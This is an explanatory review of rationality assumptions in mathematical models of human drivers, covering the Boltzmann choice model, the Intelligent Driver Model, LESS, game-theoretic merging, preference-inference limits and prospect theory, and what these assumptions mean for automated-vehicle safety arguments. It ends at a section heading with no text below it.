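# Rationality assumptions in models of human drivers and what they mean for safety claims

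## What driver models assume and which safety claims use them

A driver model is a mathematical rule that predicts or generates what a human driver does in a given traffic situation. Traffic researchers have written these models since about 1950, mostly to study congestion. Developers and regulators of automated vehicles now use them as part of the argument that the vehicles can drive safely among people, which is a more demanding use.

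An automated car is on a motorway on-ramp, and a human driver is approaching in the lane beside it. If neither changes speed, they will reach the merge point together. The driver may reasonably slow down to let the car in or press on and go first, and the automated car has a few seconds to predict which.

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, tested nine pairs of people in a simplified version of this scene. Each participant saw both cars from above, controlled only an accelerator and a brake, and knew that neither driver had the right of way. When neither car had an advantage in position or speed, the left and right drivers went first almost equally often. When one driver had an advantage, the outcome was far more predictable. In five of the ten conditions of this kind, the same driver went first in every trial that did not end in a collision.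 A driver model therefore has to assign probabilities both to merges whose outcome is nearly settled at the start and to merges that could go either way.

### Utility, rationality and noise

Models of choice usually start from utility, a number that expresses how much a person wants an outcome. For the driver in the motorway lane, going first adds utility by saving time and reduces it by risking contact. A perfectly rational driver works out the utility of every available action and always chooses the one with the highest. Rationality in this sense concerns only the step from goals to actions, so a driver with selfish or peculiar goals can be perfectly rational.

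Human drivers are not perfectly rational. In the 1950s Herbert Simon developed bounded rationality, the idea that people decide with limited information, time and reasoning. He proposed that they manage by satisficing, or searching only until they find an option that is good enough and then taking it.

Noisy rationality, or the Boltzmann model, is one formal version of bounded rationality. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call it the most common model of imperfect choice in machine learning. It gives every action some chance, and better actions a larger one:

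P(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(a′))

U(a) is the utility of action a, and the sum over all the actions open to the person makes the probabilities add up to one. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the modelled person picks the best action. At β = 0, every exponential equals one, so all actions are equally likely. As β grows without limit, the probability of the best action approaches one and the modelled person becomes perfectly rational.

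If going first is worth one unit more to the driver than yielding, the modelled driver goes first 73% of the time with β = 1, about 95% with β = 3, and more than 99% with β = 5. If the two actions are worth the same, the modelled driver goes first half the time, whatever β is. The near-even outcome that Siebinga and colleagues found in their neutral condition therefore fits a driver who reasons perfectly but values both actions equally just as well as it fits one who chooses at random.

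Choices reveal only the product of β and the scale of the utilities, as Pitis (2026) points out in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*. Doubling every utility and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged, so values of β from different studies can be compared only if the studies used the same utility scale. This complicates findings about how rational drivers are. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) fitted rationality parameters to the two vehicles in a left turn across oncoming traffic. One vehicle's parameter rose as the vehicle neared the point where the paths cross, while the other's peaked 12 metres from that point. Drivers may reason better at close range, but stakes that grow as the cars close in would produce the same pattern.

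Noisy rationality is also much narrower than bounded rationality. Under any positive β the best action remains the most probable one, so the model cannot represent a driver who chooses a worse action more often than the best one. Real errors are often systematic, such as the framing effects, loss aversion and misjudgment of very high and very low probabilities that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention. A modeller can improve the fit by changing the utilities, but then it is unclear whether the driver reasons badly or wants something else.

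### Why the formula has an exponential in it

Two derivations of the Boltzmann distribution are common. One uses the principle of maximum entropy. Suppose an observer knows only that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best attainable utility. Many probability distributions fit that description, and the observer picks the one that adds the least further information, which is the Boltzmann distribution. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) give this argument in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, where a wider margin corresponds to a smaller β.

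The other derivation treats thinking as costly. In the version that Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, worked out, a person starts from habitual probabilities p₀ and pays for every departure from them. The person's final probabilities p maximise

Σ p(a)U(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) log(p(a)/p₀(a))

The first sum is the expected utility. The second measures how far the person has moved away from habit, and 1/β sets how much each unit of that movement counts against utility. The solution makes p(a) proportional to p₀(a)exp(βU(a)), which is the earlier formula weighted by habit. If thinking takes little effort, β is large and the person almost always picks the best action. If it takes a lot of effort, β is near zero and the person falls back on p₀. This matters for the merge because a driver with no time to think would do what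 they usually do at on-ramps, which need not mean choosing each action with equal probability.

Pitis collects several more derivations of the same formula from psychology, economics and information theory. Their agreement is good evidence that the formula is mathematically natural, but much weaker evidence about drivers, because each derivation starts from a doubtful premise about how people choose. Pitis offers the axioms as advice for designing artificial agents, not as a description of people. One axiom requires the odds between two actions to stay the same when another action becomes available, which fails when some options are nearly identical.

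The satisficer in Jeon and colleagues' derivation, who is good enough *on average*, also differs from Simon's, who settles on a plan and keeps it. The participants in the merging experiment looked more like Simon's. They held a constant acceleration, changed it at a few distinct moments, and did not seem to optimise anything in between, even noisily.

### When both drivers are choosing

At a merge, each driver's best action depends on what the other does. Driver modellers have borrowed two tools from game theory to deal with this.

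In a quantal response equilibrium, every player chooses by a noisy rule, such as the Boltzmann formula, and calculates the expected utility of each action from the probabilities of the other players' actions. At equilibrium, these probabilities satisfy all the players' formulas at once, so each player is right about how often the others will yield.

Level-k models drop the requirement of mutual consistency. A level-0 driver follows a simple fixed rule, and a driver at any higher level k picks the best response to drivers one level below.

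Both approaches require the modeller to fix a number, β in one and k in the other, but drivers may not stick to one value. In *Act to Reason*, Köprülü and Yıldız (2021) let modelled drivers switch reasoning levels during a motorway merge and report more realistic outcomes than with levels set in advance.

### A driver model without choices

Plenty of driver models contain no utilities at all. The standard example is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following formula that Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing set out in 2000 in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*. It computes a car's acceleration from its speed v, the gap s to the car in front and the closing speed Δv:

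dv/dt = a [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (S/s)²]

S = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

The letter a now stands for the maximum acceleration, not for an action. S is the gap the driver wants at that moment. The other symbols are the driver's parameters, listed here with the typical values that Treiber and colleagues used.

| Parameter | Meaning | Typical value |
|---|---|---|
| v₀ | desired speed on an empty road | 120 km/h |
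| T | time headway to the car in front | 1.6 s |
| a | maximum acceleration | 0.73 m/s² |
| b | comfortable deceleration | 1.67 m/s² |
| s₀ | gap in standing traffic | 2 m |
| δ | how acceleration tapers off near v₀ | 4 |

In the merge example, suppose the automated car pulls in 40 metres ahead of a driver doing 72 km/h (20 m/s) and is travelling 5 m/s slower than the driver. The modelled driver would want a gap of 34 metres at matched speeds, and the closing speed adds another 45 metres. The desired gap is then about twice the actual one, so the last term in the bracket outweighs the rest and the modelled driver brakes at roughly 2.2 m/s².

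The IDM is a parametric model, so its form is fixed in advance and fitting it means setting a small number of values. It describes a smooth response to the vehicle in front, not a choice among actions based on preferences. While the automated car is still alongside and the driver could either yield or go first, the formula has no leader to respond to, and the modeler has to add a rule. The model is also deterministic and, by design, free of accidents. Treiber and colleagues counted that among its advantages, which it was for research on traffic jams.

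### What engineers get from such models

Boltzmann and IDM driver models have little in common mathematically, but they appeal to engineers for much the same reasons. Both need little data. Treiber and colleagues reproduced the main features of jams on stretches of German motorway up to 13 kilometres long using measurements from the two ends and varying only the time headway, T. The fitted parameters are also easy to interpret. A reviewer who sees a headway of 0.2 seconds or a desired speed of 300 km/h knows at once that something went wrong, but can't check a single weight in a neural network this way.

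A Boltzmann model also yields a prediction when the speed limit changes or a new manoeuvre becomes possible, whereas a model learned purely from recordings may have no similar data to draw on. A Boltzmann model can also be updated during an encounter. Jeon and colleagues treat each of a person's choices as evidence about that person's utilities, to be combined by Bayes' rule. An automated car could likewise revise its estimate of the utilities of the driver alongside after that driver first brakes.

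All of this depends on the model's fixed form being roughly right. If no setting of the parameters reproduces the real behaviour, the model is misspecified. The fitting procedure will still return the values that fit least badly, and they may look reasonable.

### Two meanings of "multi-modal"

In the statistical sense, "multi-modal traffic" refers to behaviour with several modes, which are the distinct things a road user may do, such as yielding or going first. An action between two modes can be worse than either. A driver can avoid a conflict at a merge point by braking or by accelerating, but a driver who does the average of the two holds a steady speed and arrives alongside the automated car. How well a single β can account for several modes is a theoretical question.

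In transport, "mixed traffic" means traffic that combines cars, cyclists and pedestrians. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, a review by Crosato, Tian and colleagues (2023), reports that most research on automated driving has looked at scenes with vehicles only. Pedestrians behave differently from vehicles. For example, the review reports that at the same time to collision (TTC), which is the distance to an approaching vehicle divided by the closing speed, more pedestrians cross in front of the faster vehicle, apparently because they judge by distance. A car three seconds away is 30 metres off at 36 km/h and 45 metres off at 54 km/h, and the larger gap looks safer.

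A pedestrian may have sensible goals and choose well enough among actions, but still perceive the wrong quantity. Tuning the rationality parameter β won't fix a model that leaves this out. A driver model can be wrong about people's rationality, their goals or what they perceive, or it can keep its parameters fixed while people change. All of these errors can produce the same wrong prediction, so you can't tell from the prediction alone which one caused it.

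### Three jobs and the claims that rest on them

How much a wrong prediction matters depends on where the driver model sits in the safety argument.

An automated car's planner, the software that selects its manoeuvres, needs a forecast of what nearby road users will do. In *Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario Leveraging Social Psychology* (2023), the merging car models the other driver as maximising a cumulative reward over a short horizon and updates its estimate of that driver's parameters during the encounter. A safety monitor, a separate program that intervenes when a planned manoeuvre looks dangerous, can use the same sort of forecast. The resulting safety claim is that the vehicle will not collide if other people behave as the model predicts. Overestimating the chance that the other driver will yield can send the car into a closing gap,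 while consistently underestimating it can leave the car stranded at the end of the ramp. Siebinga and colleagues note that many proposed controllers have adopted the assumption of utility maximisation from driver models, and they advise caution about using it to predict people.

**Simulated traffic.** Road testing alone would take too long. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) cites a calculation, based on German accident statistics, that an automated vehicle would need to drive 6.62 billion test kilometres to show that it is about twice as good as human drivers at avoiding fatal accidents. Developers therefore test in simulation, among modelled drivers, and claim that the vehicle achieved a certain score or crash rate there.

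A crash rate measured in simulation depends on both the automated vehicle and the modelled drivers around it. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that popular simulators such as SUMO, VISSIM and CARLA typically fill the road with simple rule-based drivers or replayed recordings. A replayed driver repeats the recording whatever the automated car does, so a driver who went first at a merge will go first again. A driver simulated with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which is rule-based, reacts to other cars but is never inattentive and never crashes into the car in front.

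Some simulators use theories of choice instead. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation* (2016) simulated traffic with level-k drivers and tested two automated control policies in it. *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2019) applied the same approach to junctions without traffic lights. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) used noisy rationality to generate unusual situations, giving a modelled driver several utilities, each with its own rationality parameter. If the modelled drivers are more alert or more accommodating than real ones, the simulation underestimates the automated vehicle's crash rate. Wang and colleagues therefore want some simulated drivers to misread situations and get distracted.

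A reference driver is a modelled human used as a benchmark for whether a crash was avoidable. An assessor runs the same scenario with the model in place of the automated vehicle, and if the model crashes too, the claim is that a human could not have avoided the crash. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, relies on such models.

A driver model used as a benchmark should realistically represent a careful and competent driver rather than a typical one. Researchers set the parameters of one such model using emergency braking by trained drivers. Wang and colleagues warn that if the reference driver recognises risk too late, crashes that a good human driver would have prevented count as excusable, and that an overly cautious reference driver pushes automated vehicles towards driving that holds up traffic. The range of manoeuvres matters as much as the reaction time, because if the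 modelled driver can only brake, a crash that a swerve would have avoided is classed as unavoidable.

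## Theory: one noise parameter and several possible manoeuvres

Some reference drivers can only brake, because their designers gave them no other manoeuvre. A Boltzmann model can include as many manoeuvres as the modeller lists, but the modeller then has only one parameter, β, to account for how people divide among them.

Give the driver in the motorway lane three options. Yielding is worth 1.0 and going first is worth 0.8. Hesitating halfway between the two brings both cars to the merge point together and is worth 0. The formula then gives these probabilities:

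| β | Yield | Go first | Hesitate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.005 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.02 | almost 0 |

No value of β reproduces a population in which about one driver in a hundred hesitates and the rest split evenly between yielding and going first. Hesitation falls below 1% only when β is above 4.2, and yielding is then more than twice as common as going first. For the split between yielding and going first to be 55:45 or closer, β must be about 1 or less, and at least one driver in six then hesitates.

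β sets how firmly people reject a terrible action and also how firmly they prefer a good action to one that is nearly as good. Real drivers can be unanimous about the terrible action and evenly split over the good ones.

A modeller can make the model fit by raising the value of going first to 1.0. A modeller who is free to choose the utilities can reproduce any observed frequencies exactly by setting each action's utility to the logarithm of its frequency, with β = 1. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, makes the same point about cost functions in general. A good fit obtained this way is therefore no evidence that people are noisily rational.

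The rescued model also describes a different population, in which every driver is indifferent between yielding and going first. This matters because an automated car meets drivers one at a time, and an undecided driver poses a different problem from one who decided five seconds ago.

### One way to brake and nine ways to pass

The Boltzmann formula is a special case of Luce's choice axiom, a rule from mathematical psychology. Under the axiom, the probability of choosing an option is its desirability divided by the total desirability of all the options, and setting desirability to exp(βU) gives the Boltzmann formula. The axiom fixes the odds between any two options regardless of the others, which makes its predictions unrealistic when some options are near-copies of each other.

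Suppose a planner represents the other driver's future by ten candidate paths. In one, the driver brakes. In the other nine, the driver passes in front, and these paths differ only in when the driver starts to accelerate, at intervals of a tenth of a second. If all ten have the same utility, each gets a probability of 10%, so the model predicts passing with 90% confidence. Changing β has no effect, because the utilities are equal. If the planner had sampled nine braking paths and one passing path, the same model would have predicted yielding with 90% confidence for the same driver.

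This is the duplicates problem, which the economist Gerard Debreu raised in 1960. It can also distort what a model learns about people. Suppose the driver brakes half the time, so that the one braking path is chosen as often as the nine passing paths together. A fitting procedure that treats all ten paths as separate options will match this behaviour by making braking worth 2.2/β more than passing. The driver then appears to prefer braking, but only because of how the planner counted paths.

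Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) argue in *LESS is More* that the problem is unavoidable for moving robots and people. Luce's rule was meant for separate options, but possible movements form a continuum. Every path has close neighbours, and some paths have far more than others, with few around a path through a narrow gap between two obstacles.

Their fix, LESS ("limiting errors due to similar selections"), builds on the attribute rule from economics, in which a person first chooses an attribute and then chooses among the options that have it. If the attributes are "brake" and "pass" and the driver likes them equally, each has a 50% probability, and the nine passing paths split their half equally, at about 5.6% each.

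Bobu and colleagues replace the named attributes with a path's features, which are the measured quantities that its utility depends on, such as its length or its distance from an obstacle. Paths with identical features now count as one option and split its probability. Two passes that begin a tenth of a second apart don't have identical features, though, so the next step replaces "identical" with a degree of similarity, which falls off along a bell curve as the features move apart. The result is

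p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′)

Here ξ is a path, R(ξ) is its utility with β already multiplied in, and s(ξ, ξ′) is its similarity to another path ξ′. The sum runs over all the paths, including ξ itself, and measures how crowded that part of the space is. (For a true continuum, the sum becomes an integral.)

In the ten-path example, suppose the braking path has no similarity to the others. If the nine passing paths count as fully similar to one another, each has a crowding of 9, their combined weight equals that of the braking path, and passing gets 50%. If each pair of passing paths is only half similar, the crowding is 5 and passing gets 64%. If they have no similarity at all, LESS reduces to the Boltzmann model and passing gets 90%. The prediction therefore depends heavily on the width of the bell curve, which Bobu and colleagues set automatically by fitting it to a sample of paths.

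### How well LESS predicts people

Bobu and colleagues tested the model with 80 people recruited online and excluded three for failing an attention check. In the control condition, participants saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and two equally short routes around it, and 47.5% chose the left one. A separate group saw the same grid with two more routes added on the right, similar to the existing right-hand route.

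Given the control result, the Boltzmann model predicts that the left route's share will fall to 23%, while LESS predicts that it will stay at 47.5%. The observed share was 41%, which was statistically significantly different from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction.

The second group had only 37 people, so a true share anywhere from about 25% to 57% could easily have produced this result. That makes it decent evidence against the Boltzmann prediction but weak evidence that LESS is right. Participants also favoured one of the three right-hand routes over the other two, which neither model predicted. The task was also quite different from merging, since participants chose a drawn line on a screen with no time pressure and nobody else moving.

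The same researchers also tested how well a robot infers preferences using each model. They generated 1,200 sets of simulated demonstrations from each model and found that inference worked better when the robot assumed the model that had produced the data. Because this was true of both models, the result can't show which one describes people. It does show that if people behave as LESS predicts, a robot using the Boltzmann model learns too little from a demonstration with many similar alternatives and too much from one with few.

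In a last experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, and the robot inferred their preferences by comparing each demonstration with a random sample of alternative paths. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, the LESS inferences varied less between samples of 100 paths or fewer, but this advantage disappeared with 300 or more. With all 12 demonstrations pooled, LESS became the less consistent of the two models. An automated car that predicts one driver from a small set of candidate paths is closer to the case where LESS helped, but the study did not test driving.

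LESS also does not solve the three-option example. Yielding and going first are not near-copies of each other, and neither has more similar alternatives than the other, so β and the utilities still determine the ratio of their probabilities.

### The average of two manoeuvres

Some predictors avoid dividing probability among manoeuvres by predicting just one path. Suppose that, three seconds from now, half of all drivers in this situation will be 10 metres ahead of the automated car and half will be 10 metres behind it. Their average position is alongside the car, where none of them will be.

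A predictor trained to minimise its average squared error will nonetheless predict that position. That prediction is 10 metres off for every driver, so its average squared error is 100. Predicting "10 metres ahead" would be exactly right for half the drivers but 20 metres off for the rest, which gives a higher average squared error of 200.

Adding an error margin doesn't necessarily help. A bell curve with the correct average and spread still peaks alongside the automated car and puts 38% of its probability within 5 metres of that point. Noisy rationality has the same weakness when a driver's utility has a single peak. If utility falls with the square of the distance from one ideal acceleration, the Boltzmann formula gives a bell curve around that acceleration, and β only changes its width.

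Schmerling, Leung and colleagues (2017), in *Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning for Human-Robot Interaction*, recorded how often real drivers split in this way. In a driving simulator, 19 pairs of people completed 1,105 trials in which they had to swap lanes within 135 metres. At equal speeds, the driver who started in the left lane passed in front 38% of the time. In other trials, one car was 2 metres per second faster but started behind. If the cars were due to draw level after one second, the left driver passed in front in 86% of trials when faster and 7% when slower. If they were due to draw level after three seconds, the figures were 67% and 24%. Who went first depended less on the starting conditions when the drivers had more time to settle the order.

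A planner can also overlook a manoeuvre by assuming that the other driver will respond optimally. Schmerling and colleagues criticise an earlier planner that did this. Its designers used the Boltzmann formula to estimate what drivers want, but the planner assumed an optimal human response when choosing the car's own manoeuvre. In the three-option example, such a planner would assume that the other driver yields, although the model with β = 5 gives a 27% chance that the driver goes first. Schmerling and colleagues call this reasoning dangerous when it misses a critical outcome, and they cite Google's report of a February 2016 accident involving one of its automated cars.

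### Rational drivers and an open outcome

So far the split between manoeuvres has come from noise or from differences among drivers. It can also arise between two identical, perfectly rational drivers who know exactly what they want. Each cell in the following table gives driver A's utility first and driver B's second.

| | B yields | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **A goes** | 2, 1 | −7, −7 |

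Each driver most prefers to go first, then to go second, then for both to hesitate, and least prefers to collide. If A goes and B yields, neither can do better by changing only their own action, so this is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse. Rationality alone doesn't determine which equilibrium occurs, so both drivers can reason flawlessly and still not know which one they are in.

In a third equilibrium, each driver goes with a probability of 20%. Exactly one driver then goes in 32% of encounters, both wait in 64%, and they collide in 4%. Perfectly rational behaviour can therefore result in A going first, B going first, both waiting, or an occasional crash.

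Raising β makes the modelled drivers more rational, but with these utilities it also makes the model's prediction less definite. At β = 0.4, two Boltzmann drivers have a single quantal response equilibrium, in which each goes about 35% of the time. Above roughly β = 0.44, there are three equilibria. At β = 1, A goes 88% of the time and B almost never, or the reverse, or each goes 29% of the time.

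A modeller who reports one of these solutions has chosen it for other reasons. In level-k models, the choice follows from assumptions about how drivers reason. If a level-0 driver always goes, a level-1 driver yields and a level-2 driver goes, so two level-1 drivers both wait and two level-2 drivers collide. Real drivers probably settle who goes first by speed, position, custom or a flash of the headlights, none of which appears in the table.

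A third possible explanation for the near-even results that Siebinga and colleagues found, besides random or indifferent drivers, is therefore that both drivers want to go first. A low fitted β would then be the wrong description of the drivers, because the uncertainty comes from the encounter and not from either driver's reasoning.

### Goals and errors in the same behaviour

Misdiagnosis of this kind is hard to rule out, because behaviour alone doesn't show which parts of it came from a person's goals and which from their mistakes. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer goals from behaviour, usually by assuming that people are noisily rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what can be inferred without that assumption.

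They describe a person using a reward function, which represents the person's goals, and a planner, a rule that turns those goals into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, bias and error. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

Their first theorem is that, for any behaviour and any goals, some planner produces that behaviour from those goals. The proof takes one line, since a planner can ignore the goals. A driver who always yields at on-ramps might be a competent driver who likes letting people in, might have no preference and be acting from habit, or might strongly want to go first and choose the wrong action every time.

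Watching a driver for longer can't determine both what the driver wants and how rationally the driver pursues it. The ambiguity remains even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. A small version of it appears in the Boltzmann formula, where reversing the sign of β and of every utility leaves βU unchanged. A driver who reliably pursues a goal therefore has the same choice probabilities as one who reliably defeats the opposite goal.

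Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help much. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair of planner and goals. Reversing both signs adds barely any code, and a pair whose planner produces the behaviour while ignoring all goals is among the simplest.

They also conjecture that the explanation a sensible person would give is much more complicated than these degenerate ones. This is the weaker part of the paper. They argue that human biases are intricate and that nobody has found a simple account of them, but that shows only that the sensible explanation is complicated. It could still be the simplest one that fits, because human behaviour is complicated too. The result about reversed signs doesn't depend on the conjecture.

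Nobody designing an automated car seriously believes that drivers are trying to crash and failing. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that observed driving alone can't justify this confidence. It also depends on what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people plausibly want and what counts as a mistake. Some of these are easy to supply for driving, such as that people want to arrive unhurt. It is harder to say why a driver follows half a second behind the next car. The driver may enjoy the risk, be in a hurry, or misjudge how long it takes to stop.

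The explanations all predict the same behaviour for the same driver in the same conditions, so it doesn't matter which is right if the model is used only there. It matters once the conditions change, because a driver who knowingly accepts the risk may drop back on a wet road, while one who misjudges stopping distances may not. The Boltzmann model's advantage in new conditions therefore depends on separating goals from errors correctly.

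### What a wrong assumption about errors does to inferred goals

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider it unrealistic to expect a model of human error ever to be free of all misspecification, so they think the useful question is how much misspecification an inference can tolerate.

How much misspecification the inference tolerates depends on which part of the model is wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that inference which assumes perfect rationality tolerates no misspecification, while the Boltzmann model tolerates many kinds. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that the Boltzmann model tolerates any error in β. This makes sense because a wrong β only rescales the inferred utilities.

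The same two papers found no such tolerance for errors about what a person's actions will lead to, or about discounting, which is how much less the person cares about later outcomes than immediate ones. Even a tiny error in either can, in principle, make the inferred goals badly wrong. A driver model could easily contain such an error, for example if it assumes that drivers look ten seconds ahead when they look three, or if it gets a car's braking distance wrong.

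These are worst-case theorems, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give some reason to think that typical cases are better. They begin with their own worst case, constructing for any set of observed actions a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose inferred goals are far from the true ones. They do this by altering the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

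They then prove a more hopeful result under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, once a change in someone's goals has made an action less attractive, more of the same change must not make it attractive again. If this holds for both the person and the model, then

expected squared error in the inferred goals ≤ (2/c) × D

D measures how far the model's choice probabilities are from the person's, and c is a constant that is larger when the condition holds more strongly. Halving the error in the driver model halves the bound on the error in the inferred goals.

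Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in small grid worlds and in a simulated moon-landing game, including with demonstrations from real people. They also assume that the data would identify the goals uniquely if the model were right, which sets aside Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. The log-concavity condition is least likely to hold for the mixed populations of drivers that cause trouble here. A population with several types of driver can violate it even when every type satisfies it, because a sum of log-concave functions need not be log-concave.

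The most direct evidence on driving comes from simulation. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tried to infer the goals of simulated people with known goals and biases, because a real person's true goals can't be looked up to check the answer. When the simulated people had systematic biases and the inference assumed noisy rationality, the results were sometimes worse than keeping the initial guess and ignoring the behaviour. Using the wrong model of the person also badly harmed inference in a simulated merging task.

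One of their examples shows how this happens. A short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. The Boltzmann model doesn't include short-sightedness, so under that model the person appears to value the small reward nearly as much as the large one. Similarly, a driver who settles in behind a lorry without looking far enough ahead to see the free lane would appear to like driving slowly.

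Biases can also make goals easier to infer if the model includes them. In the merging task, Chan and colleagues gave the simulated driver one of four sets of goals. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the other two cars whatever the goals were, so the merge revealed almost nothing about them. A driver who planned only three steps ahead did the same, except when the goals put a lot of weight on speed. With those goals, the driver left the road to overtake. That difference provided about half of the information needed to tell the four sets apart.

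Inference that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still often beat inference that assumed noisy rationality. This is encouraging for improving driver models bit by bit, but modellers still have to know which biases to include. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise this objection to adding known biases to any model, because the model's accuracy then depends on what psychologists have discovered so far.

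*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) applies the Boltzmann formula to whole ways of behaving rather than to single actions. A modelled person can then make the same mistake repeatedly, and an observer can learn to expect it. The paper also suggests testing noisy rationality on people whose goals are known, because a model that can't explain their behaviour can't be used to recover the right goals for other people.

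### Noisy rationality inside each intention

A defender of noisy rationality has a good answer to the three-option example, which is that it mixed up two kinds of driver. Suppose each driver has an intention z that the automated car can't see, either to yield or to go first, and is noisily rational given that intention. The model becomes

P(a) = Σ P(z) × exp(βU_z(a)) / Σ exp(βU_z(a′))

where the outer sum runs over intentions and the sum in the denominator runs over actions. P(z) is the share of drivers with intention z, and U_z is the utility of each action to such a driver. Let half the drivers intend to yield and value yielding at 1 and everything else at 0. Let the other half value going first at 1 and everything else at 0. With β = 5, 49.7% of drivers yield, 49.7% go first and 0.7% hesitate. This is the crowd that no single β could produce.

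The earlier explanation, which assumed that every driver is indifferent, produces nearly the same totals, but the two explanations give different predictions when the situation changes. Suppose traffic closing in from behind makes yielding worth 0.2 less to everyone. Among indifferent drivers with β = 5, the share who yield drops from 50% to 27%. Among drivers with firm intentions, it drops only to 48%. A modeller who has only the totals from one situation can't know which drop to expect.

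The two explanations also differ within a single encounter. If the driver starts to brake, the probability that the driver meant to yield is over 99% under the model with intentions, and the model's next prediction changes accordingly. In the model of an indifferent driver, there is no intention to infer, so braking leads to no such update.

The drawback is that the modeller has to list the intentions beforehand. A driver who is looking at a phone, for example, may hold a steady speed. Holding speed is an equally rare slip under either listed intention, so observing it leaves the odds at 50–50. However many moments pass without a decisive move, the model still assigns a 99% probability to one at the next moment. Adding "inattentive" to the list would fix this case, but not that of a driver who is about to move onto the hard shoulder.

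Schmerling and colleagues point out that an earlier system for predicting several manoeuvres took its modes from a fixed list of driving behaviours chosen in advance. They try to learn the modes instead. Their neural network has a hidden variable with a limited number of values, and during training these values came to stand for different responses, such as accelerating or slowing down. The network makes no assumption about what drivers want or how well they reason.

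This approach loses most of the Boltzmann model's appeal. The network learned from about 77,000 overlapping excerpts of the 1,105 trials, all from one type of manoeuvre in one simulator, and it predicts only 1.5 seconds ahead. The designers still decide how many values the hidden variable can take. They acknowledge that the system is "essentially blind" to behaviour absent from its data, so it can predict an intention only if the recordings include it, whereas with the Boltzmann model the modeller had to think of it.

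## Controlled experiments with human participants

Researchers can't separate people's goals from their mistakes just by watching them drive. In an experiment, they can partly solve this problem by setting the goals with points, fines or instructions, and then observing how well people pursue them.

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, begin with a choice between $100 for certain and an 80% chance of $130. The gamble pays $104 on average, but people tend to take the certain $100. If utility equals expected money, the Boltzmann formula gives the certain option a probability of

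P(certain) = 1 / (1 + exp(4β))

The predicted probability of taking the certain money is 50% at β = 0 and lower at every positive β (40% at β = 0.1, for example). If 70 out of 100 people take the certain money, the best-fitting β is therefore zero, and the fitted model describes a group with a clear preference as choosing at random.

The people who prefer the certain $100 could still be perfectly rational if each extra dollar is worth a little less to them than the one before. With utility equal to the square root of money, the certain option is worth 10 and the gamble about 9.1. But if a modeller uses an obvious measure of utility, such as money or travel time, adjusting β won't correct the prediction.

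### Distorted rewards and distorted odds

Kwon and colleagues instead use cumulative prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. In this theory people respond to distorted versions of both the rewards and the probabilities. The value of a reward R is

v(R) = R^α if R ≥ 0

v(R) = −λ(−R)^κ if R < 0

The exponents α and κ lie between 0 and 1. When they are below 1, the difference between $0 and $100 feels larger than the difference between $1,000 and $1,100. A λ above 1 makes a loss count for more than a gain of the same size. Probabilities go through a weighting function:

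w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here γ also lies between 0 and 1, and it has a separate value for losses. With γ = 0.6, a person treats a 5% chance as if it were 13% and an 80% chance as if it were 60%.

The theory is called cumulative because it ranks the possible outcomes of an action before weighting them. The best gain, with probability p₁, gets the weight w(p₁). The next best, with probability p₂, gets w(p₁ + p₂) − w(p₁), which is how much it adds to the weighted chance of doing at least that well. Losses work the same way, starting from the worst. Kwon and colleagues rescale the weights to sum to one, multiply each by the value of its outcome, and add the results.

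With α = 0.9 and γ = 0.6, the certain $100 is valued at 63 and the gamble at 48, so the modelled person prefers the certain money. Kwon and colleagues put these values into the Boltzmann formula in place of the ordinary utilities, so their model keeps the noisy choice and changes only how the options are valued. If λ, γ and both exponents equal one, it reduces to the ordinary Boltzmann model. With five extra parameters, it should never fit the same data worse than the ordinary model, but Kwon and colleagues warn that it could overfit when data are scarce.

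### Thirty people and a yellow light

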